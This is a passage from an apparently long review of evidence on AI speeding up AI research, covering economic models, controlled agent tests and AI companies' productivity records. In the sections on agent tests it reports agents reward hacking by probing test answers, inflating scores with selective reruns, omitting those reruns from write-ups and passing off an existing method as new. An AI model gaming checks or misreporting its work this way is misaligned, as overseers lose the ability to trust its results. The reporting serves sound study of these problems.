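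Neither result is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same value for every company and year, even though that number is the key input in the second version. The figure of a third is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

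The first version has better data behind it, but it is also shaky. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold between substitutes and complements. The estimate also falls sharply once the size of the main training runs enters the calculation, which should make no difference if, as the first version assumes, only raw compute matters.

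The main disagreement is about whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. If a company can learn what it needs from an AI model a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many experiments. A fixed reduction in experiment size doesn't remove the limit in the second version of the economic model, because the number of experiments still stops growing when compute does. More efficient software doesn't remove it either, because it raises the effective compute for experiments and for the main training run equally. The limit would loosen if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting large results from small ones, but nobody has measured whether they do.

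### Tasks that only people can do

All of these models assume that AI has taken over all research. Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, covers the period before that, when some tasks still need people. It splits software progress into efficiency, meaning how much research AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do, and capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do.

Lasting acceleration requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the overall speed, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, AI can take on more tasks, but a company with a fixed number of chips has to divide the same amount of AI labour among them.

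Each part has its own r, which has to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07 for efficiency. That is barely above the threshold, and the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software and the rest to compute. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he infers that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work people still do. He estimates the returns for capability at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

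The 60% figure is probably the least reliable part of this estimate, because METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, not to sample researchers' daily work. If real research contains more long projects than the test does, each doubling lets AI take over less of the remaining work. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, the share is about 30%.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from such ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. His firmer finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, as it had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Acceleration never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

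The model leaves out the possibility of a shortage of chips for experiments, which could prevent acceleration even where both conditions hold. It also gives little weight to AI that is better than any person at a task such as choosing research directions, because it counts such an AI only as a more efficient one. Some forecasters expect this ability to matter most.

### Measuring the feedback loop

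Cunningham and colleagues instead try to measure the loop in AI companies as they are now. They break it into three steps. More research effort makes software more efficient, more efficient software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Economists express the strength of each step as an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the loop. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even without growth in compute or human staff.

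They use a value of 1 for the first step, because software efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling software efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. Those 4.5 points have to roughly double research effort to keep the loop going, or about 15% more effort for each point.

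The third step has almost no direct evidence, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough comparison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, so the true figure is probably lower.

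This suggests that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that conclusion is uncertain. The 15% threshold assumes that software efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of tenfold growth. Using that in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the observed 9%. But research inputs have probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has been rising, so the current figure may be higher.

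In their model, progress could also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose AI is good at making programs run faster on chips but bad at inventing new model designs. If a program already uses its chips at 50% efficiency, using them more efficiently can at most double its speed. After that, the lack of new designs limits progress. AI might also improve rapidly at problems where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, but not much at other work. AI research could then accelerate while the wider economy changed little.

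Over a longer period, compute would grow, because companies would spend revenue from more capable AI on more chips. This second path could keep the feedback loop going even if software improvements alone were too weak to do so. It is slower, because companies have to build data centres and chip factories.

### The overall case

Chan and colleagues, who include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, conclude that a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one. They assess the main obstacles to it. They find the evidence on diminishing returns favourable, citing the estimates of r above 1, and the evidence on compute mixed, because of Whitfill and Wu's two answers. They expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace, though AI can produce its own training data in fields where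 it can check results quickly, including much of AI research. They have only a theoretical result on tasks that are hard to automate, which is that automation can outrun them if it advances quickly enough. They have no direct evidence on slow processes such as long training runs.

This is a reasonable case for taking the possibility seriously, but the favourable evidence rests on a few numbers. The estimates of r above 1 come from Ho and Whitfill, who doubt both the data and the model. The papers also share authors and sources, and when they agree, they are often using the same data. Whitfill and Wu helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Davidson and Eth helped write the paper by Chan and colleagues, and Tadepalli takes his figure for staff growth partly from Ho and Whitfill.

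### Evidence that would tell the models apart

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have little more to learn from historical statistics and should run experiments instead. A company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of compute and compare what they discover. If teams with a tenth of the chips found nearly as many improvements, experimental compute would be a weak limit on progress. Researchers could also check how often an improvement found in a small model still works in a large one. Only a few companies can afford to run that check at full scale.

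Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper tests. A company could vary how much AI labour teams get instead of how many people they have. It could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If σ is close to zero, doubling only one should help very little and doubling both should help a lot. If σ is 2, doubling only one should raise research output by almost half.

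Spending records would also be useful, because AI is making research labour cheaper. Companies should put a growing share of their research budgets into AI labour if labour and experiments are substitutes, and a shrinking share if they are complements. Cunningham and colleagues note OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This is only weak evidence of substitution, because the share may have started out tiny, and OpenAI would have begun using more AI labour anyway once the agents were good enough.

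Tadepalli thinks the most valuable measurement is how quickly better software lowers the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance, since existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published in November 2026, covers a related quantity, the efficiency of training. If a company also published its research labour and experimental compute, outsiders could test the economic models directly. If AI labour grew tenfold while compute for experiments doubled, research output would rise about fivefold at σ = 2 but only twofold at σ = 0.

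## Controlled tests of AI systems doing AI research

The economic models calculate how fast progress would be if AI could do a given share of research. To find out how much research AI can do now, researchers run controlled tests. They set a task, fix the time and compute available, and compare the AI's result with what people have achieved.

Agents do best when a computer can score each attempt quickly. On one such problem, agents costing $22 an hour beat experienced researchers. They have done much worse when they had to come up with a new method or decide for themselves what would answer a question. Most tests so far used models at least one generation behind the current ones, so today's models might do better.

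### Human programmers with and without AI

The most modest use of AI in research is to help a human programmer. Programmers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't in skill or in the work they do, so a simple comparison between them is weak evidence of AI's effect. A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning when a programmer may use AI.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports the best-known trial of this kind, run by METR. In it, 16 programmers did 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the programmers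 believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. This is a good reason to be careful with self-reported gains, such as the fourfold increase in productivity that Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

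METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that required them to do half their tasks without it. The pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, so the data left out these potential tenfold speed-ups. METR also had trouble measuring time, since developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. It concludes that AI probably sped up these developers more than its estimates indicate, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much.

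Participants in both trials were working on open-source software, not AI research, and writing code faster won't necessarily produce research results sooner. METR has considered having each developer work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would make keen AI users even less willing to join.

### Problems with a score

In other tests, an agent works alone on a problem with a numerical score, such as the speed of a program or the accuracy of a trained model. METR's RE-Bench, an early example released in 2024, compared agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The agents gained little from extra time, so the experts were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored about twice as high with 32.

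Later models have made progress on such problems over much longer periods, and some have gone beyond small adjustments. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* ("SOTA" means state of the art) describes a contest to train a small image-recognition model as quickly as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found mostly small savings, chiefly by cutting training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Claude Fable started from a more advanced program, which the other two had failed to improve, and made it faster with new changes.

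The most impressive result comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic paper in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem in alignment research, the work of getting AI to pursue the aims its developers intend. People may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. The agents worked on a small-scale version of this problem, in which they had to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, which are often wrong. The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

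Wen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the two models a method closed:

gap closed = (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) ÷ (best accuracy − weak model's accuracy)

The best accuracy is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct answers. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the best accuracy is 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% scores 0.5.

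In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best scored 0.23. After five more days, AI agents reached 0.97, having worked a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents had some advantages over the two researchers. They had the code for the human methods from the start, and they worked 800 hours in total, about seven times the researchers' 112 hours if the researchers worked eight-hour days. But the agents did that work in five days, while one person working full-time would need about five months to work 800 hours.

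The researchers helped by giving each agent a different, loosely described direction to explore. When they ran nine agents without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own answers. They progressed more slowly and ended with a lower score. This supports the concern that copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, although in this case a list of directions largely prevented the problem.

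The score of 0.97 probably overstates how good the agents' methods are in general. The agents could submit unlimited attempts and see the test score each time, so they could fit their methods to that particular test. Results on other data are better evidence. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to checking mathematics answers and computer code, changing only the settings. The highest-scoring method worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics.

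Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they didn't set the method up well. They also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they had worked with, which seriously limits their use in a company's main products.

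Some of the agents raised their scores without solving the problem, a behaviour called reward hacking. Some changed their answer to a single test question, resubmitted everything and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On the coding task, agents were supposed to learn from the weak model's judgements whether programs worked, but they ran the programs instead. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

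Cheating can make any automatic score hard to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested. The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

A broader test from December 2026 shows how uneven the abilities of current models are. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks contributed by about 60 AI researchers, ranging from choosing training data to designing models. An agent starts with a working solution and has to improve it. Its score is the percentage of the gap between the starting solution's score and the best possible score that it closes. For example, if the starting solution solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has closed 71% of the gap.

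GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 13 models, closing 29.7% of the gap on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. These percentages don't show how far the models are behind human researchers, because the best possible score may be perfect accuracy, which humans might not get near either.

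### Inventing a training method

An agent can sometimes get a high score through many small adjustments, without any new ideas. Epoch AI designed InnovationEval to test whether AI can invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The agents had to find a new technique for post-training, the later stage of training in which a model learns to give better answers. Epoch AI then compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that the agents had never seen.

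GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, to try to beat a strong existing method. They had no internet access, so they could not look up the answer. They had to do the whole project, including finding an idea, writing the code, running the experiments and deciding what to try next.

Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to SDPO, and Fable 5's brought no improvement at all. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains from breaking the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

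Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best ones. Scores vary by chance from run to run. If the standard deviation is one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will typically score about 1.5 points above the average. The models' records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of a model saved during training). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measurements, and Sol's write-up omitted them.

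The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They explained in detail how techniques that had little effect worked, and barely mentioned the existing work those techniques were based on. Owen and Bye couldn't tell whether the models were deliberately cheating, confused or inconsistent. Whatever the cause, a person would have to check every result, which would use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

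Before Epoch AI finished its report, OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both models appeared to remember its details, so the test could still show whether they could make the technique work but not whether they could invent it. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing that it had used an existing method. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the models had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one.

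This evidence comes from a single technique, and the comparison is demanding because SDPO worked well enough to publish, while many human projects of the same size produce nothing comparable. A fairer test would give the same task and chips to human researchers who hadn't seen the paper. Owen and Bye also point out that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. Epoch AI plans to repeat the test, but it will need new papers each time because later models will have learned the answers to the old ones.

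### Two unpublished research questions

InnovationEval gave agents a measure of success, but many research questions don't come with one, and part of the work is deciding what evidence would answer them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two such questions.

The experimenters chose two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an agent the main question from each paper and asked it to write its own paper. One of the original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. The agents couldn't have learned the findings in training or found them online, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same questions.

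The first question was about how well developers can control personas, the characters that a language model can take on. For the second, the agent had to find a way to detect when tables of data have changed so much that a model making predictions from them may no longer be reliable.

Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a program that gives a model tools and lets it start other agents. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, GPUs for experiments and full internet access.

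The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with their GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to patch a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed in advance had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

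The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the one on tables scored 1, both clear rejections. The reviewers thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents dropped the ideas after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the papers very hard to read.

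The agents failed even though they had time and money left. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Both spent less than half of their $3,000. The original researchers had much more time and computing power, and Kirgis and colleagues didn't test what a human researcher could do in the same six days. But an agent that stops early would probably not have used extra time well.

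The agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers, including another agent that saw only the finished paper. Over fifteen rounds, that reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they did not design a stronger experiment or start again with a different approach.

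Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own coding program, Codex. Sol made a different mistake with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, but its paper had many of the same weaknesses. Sol did use a real dataset in which the data had changed, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial changes.

None of these agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. Sol recorded its hypotheses and reported a negative finding, although in InnovationEval it left its reruns out of its write-up. One possible explanation is that a numerical score is easy for an agent to inflate. The two tests differed in many other ways, though, so they can't show that the score was the cause.

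Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approaches to the agents'. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that their known position on recursive self-improvement could have influenced their choices. The paper describes that position as doubt that a runaway process is imminent. To reduce this risk, they worked with people who held other views and released much of the evidence. The faults were so basic that a friendlier reviewer would probably have rejected the papers too.

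The study also left out the strongest model available at the time. Kirgis and colleagues write that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits also applied in InnovationEval, they may partly explain why Fable 5 did so badly.

### A paper that passed peer review

In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) submitted three papers written by their system, The AI Scientist, for conference review. The reviewers didn't know which papers AI had written, so they couldn't favour or penalise them for it. The system proposes ideas and searches the literature to discard those too similar to earlier work. It then writes the code, tries many versions of each experiment, develops the most promising ones further and writes a paper about the results.

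Yamada and colleagues submitted three AI-generated papers, with the organisers' permission, to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading AI conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it, but Yamada and colleagues withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The other two fell below the threshold.

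This shows that in 2025 an AI system could produce a paper good enough to pass the first round of review at a workshop, but not that it could do so reliably. One of the system's three papers passed, and the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The workshop was also looking for interesting negative results, which suited the successful paper. Yamada and colleagues did not edit the text, but they selected the most promising ideas and results at each stage. They judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

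Peer review is also an unreliable measure of quality. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of those accepted. AI papers are cheap to produce, so a developer could submit dozens and announce only the successes. The result from The AI Scientist is more informative than such a selective report, because Yamada and colleagues reported all three of their submissions.

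They also used an AI reviewer to score papers written by different models, and newer models got higher scores. But the AI reviewer is not a very good judge. On 2025 conference papers, which it could not have seen in training, it accepted 52% of those the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of those the conference had accepted. Its accuracy, averaged over the two groups, was about 66%. Human reviewers were equally accurate but mostly made the opposite mistake, wrongly accepting 17% and wrongly rejecting 52%. The upward trend is probably real, but scores from such a lenient reviewer are poor evidence of how close the papers are to a publishable standard.

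### Why a score helps

If an agent gets a score after each attempt, it can make hundreds of attempts and keep whatever improves the score, even if it has poor judgement about which ideas are promising. Without a score, it has to decide whether a dataset is good enough, or whether an experiment failed because the idea was bad or because the test was weak. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were worst at these decisions.

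But a score is not enough by itself. The models did badly on InnovationEval and on the pre-training tasks in RSI Bench, although both had one. The agents in Anthropic's study had an easier job. Each training run took less than two hours, so they could test many ideas, and the best human-tuned method had closed only 23% of the gap, which left a lot of room for improvement. In InnovationEval, the agents had to beat a method that was already strong. This suggests that agents do best when easy improvements remain and each attempt is quick, though none of these tests varied one condition at a time.

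People could make more research suitable for AI by turning open questions into problems with a score. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing measures that agents can score well on without gaming them. AI reviewers could in principle score whole research papers, and developers could then train agents to do better research by rewarding them for good reviews. The reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues correctly rejected two bad papers, but they had no good paper to judge, so they may reject everything. The AI Scientist's reviewer accepts too many papers, and an agent in training could learn to exploit that.

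Researchers also disagree about how much AI companies need agents that can handle open questions. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to make rapid progress on work that a computer can check, such as making models run more efficiently. They don't think this will lead to explosive progress, because the rest of the research would hold it back. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. Wen and colleagues question whether good research judgement is necessary, since trying a wide enough variety of ideas might work just as well. That is plausible for a small model that trains in two hours, but much less so for a training run that takes months on tens of thousands of chips.

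## What AI companies' own records show

Outside testers have to build problems for agents to solve, but AI companies can study their own daily work. They know who wrote each piece of code, how long agents ran, how many experiments people started and how good the resulting models were. Between June and October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published some of these figures. AI does a great deal of the coding at all three companies, but there is much less evidence that this makes AI itself improve faster.

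### Who writes the code and who leads the work

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure includes only production code and is probably a little low, because Anthropic's tools can't trace every line Claude wrote.

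AI also writes most production code at Google DeepMind. Yet according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute to the work. Both can be true because a person can steer a change without writing any of its code. If an engineer describes a change and corrects the AI's approach twice while it writes every line, that change still counts toward the 88%.

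In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development. That is far below 80% because Claude can write the code for a project that a person conceived and directs. The 26% also depends more on judgement, because it is harder to determine who led a project than who wrote a line of code. It doesn't show that Anthropic is ahead of Google, where about 12% of code changes needed no human steering, because Google's figure covers only code changes.

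OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and measured the result, so outsiders have little to check the claim against. The definition is also modest because it leaves out open questions, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did badly on those. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

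Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June the ratio was still below one, so it at least tripled over the summer. But the ratio measures effort, so a wasted agent-workday counts as much as a productive one.

The number of experiments per active experimenter comes closer to measuring research. In August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. By then researchers were using the company's coding agent, Codex, more, and they also had more compute. Either could explain the rise. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

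### How good the work is

Anthropic has published several measures of quality, and a Claude model does the grading in two of them. In one, Claude grades the company's own coding sessions, counting a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Staff probably changed what they asked for as the models improved, so the rise could understate Claude's progress if they gave it harder problems, or overstate it if they learned which problems to avoid.

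In another test, Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training. Still, the comparison between models is fair, and the results agree with the controlled tests in which agents did best when they had a score to improve.

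Anthropic also tested models' research judgement. It found 129 moments, in sessions from January to March 2026, where one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to each of those moments and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the human had suggested the better step. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

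These were moments when the researcher was known to have done poorly, so the model had an easy opponent. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been a strong one, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. The two results together allow a rough calculation. If researchers go wrong at a share q of their steps, the model's suggestion is better at this share of all steps:

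0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

This exceeds one half only if q is above about 68%. A model with these scores would therefore improve on Anthropic's researchers overall only if those researchers went wrong at more than two-thirds of their steps, which is hard to believe. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is evidence of better judgement, but it doesn't mean the model should choose the direction of research.

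### More code does not mean as many more results

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Two studies of programmers outside the AI companies give some idea of how large such an overstatement can be.

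*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled. (A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues review before merging.) The share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra work was not simply rubbish. But people who know their employer is counting pull requests can split one change into two, or make small changes they would once have skipped. A change can also stay in the codebase without being very useful.

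Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied a later stage of the process, the release of software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match either. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 times the activity for 1.3 times the releases).

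Some of the missing output is probably waiting for review. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, writes that AI moved her team's bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Anthropic reports the same problem, which Amdahl's law predicts, and now has Claude check every proposed change. Anthropic found in a retrospective analysis that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site, so people still have to find the rest. Its staff also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

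People also use AI for work that they would otherwise never have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent four years on it, so the fixes made Anthropic's system more reliable without moving the company four years ahead.

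Anthropic tried to allow for this in a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, which produced the fourfold estimate that Cunningham and colleagues used. Anthropic asked staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. It believes the true gain was somewhat lower than the fourfold median, partly because METR has evidence that developers can overestimate such gains.

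### Whether the companies are progressing faster

The feedback loop depends on how quickly the models improve. Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

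AI may have supplied some of the research effort that helped keep the rate steady. If improvements get harder to find, as most of the economic models assume, progress would slow without extra effort. But Google's report shows that AI can write most of a leading company's code without the company's output obviously speeding up.

Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, sounded more enthusiastic. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International's account, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), is about how often new models come out, which can increase without the models improving any faster. The lab's work may also have changed since October. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement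 and the October report did, so the report deserves more weight for the period it describes.

Google has documented some cases of AI improving the tools that AI depends on. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in May that AlphaEvolve, its AI system for finding better algorithms, had helped design the company's next AI chips. It also cut the amount of data that Google's Spanner database writes for each original request by 20%. These savings are useful, but a more efficient database does little to make the next model better at research.

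The best evidence of an acceleration comes from an outside review of Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, examining data on model performance, compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. They tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

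Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

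If METR's central figures are right, progress was about 1.6 times as fast with AI as it would have been without it. If the old pace was 1, the new pace was 1.9, and AI accounted for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. Without AI, the pace would therefore have been about 1.2.

That is far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but the two numbers can both be right. Ho and Whitfill gave compute two-thirds of the weight in research and labour one-third. With those weights, four times as much labour raises the combined research input by a factor of 4^(1/3), which is also about 1.6. The close match is surely partly luck, because both figures are so uncertain, but the calculation shows how researchers could get four times as much done while the company's models improved only somewhat faster.

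### Pretraining loss

Benchmarks wear out as models approach full marks, and companies can train for them. OpenAI has therefore proposed a more basic measure of progress. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model that has finished pretraining predicts the next token in text it has not seen:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second, and so on through all n tokens. A model that gave two tokens probabilities of 50% and 25% would have a loss of (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2, or 1.04. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is about 2.8, which means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

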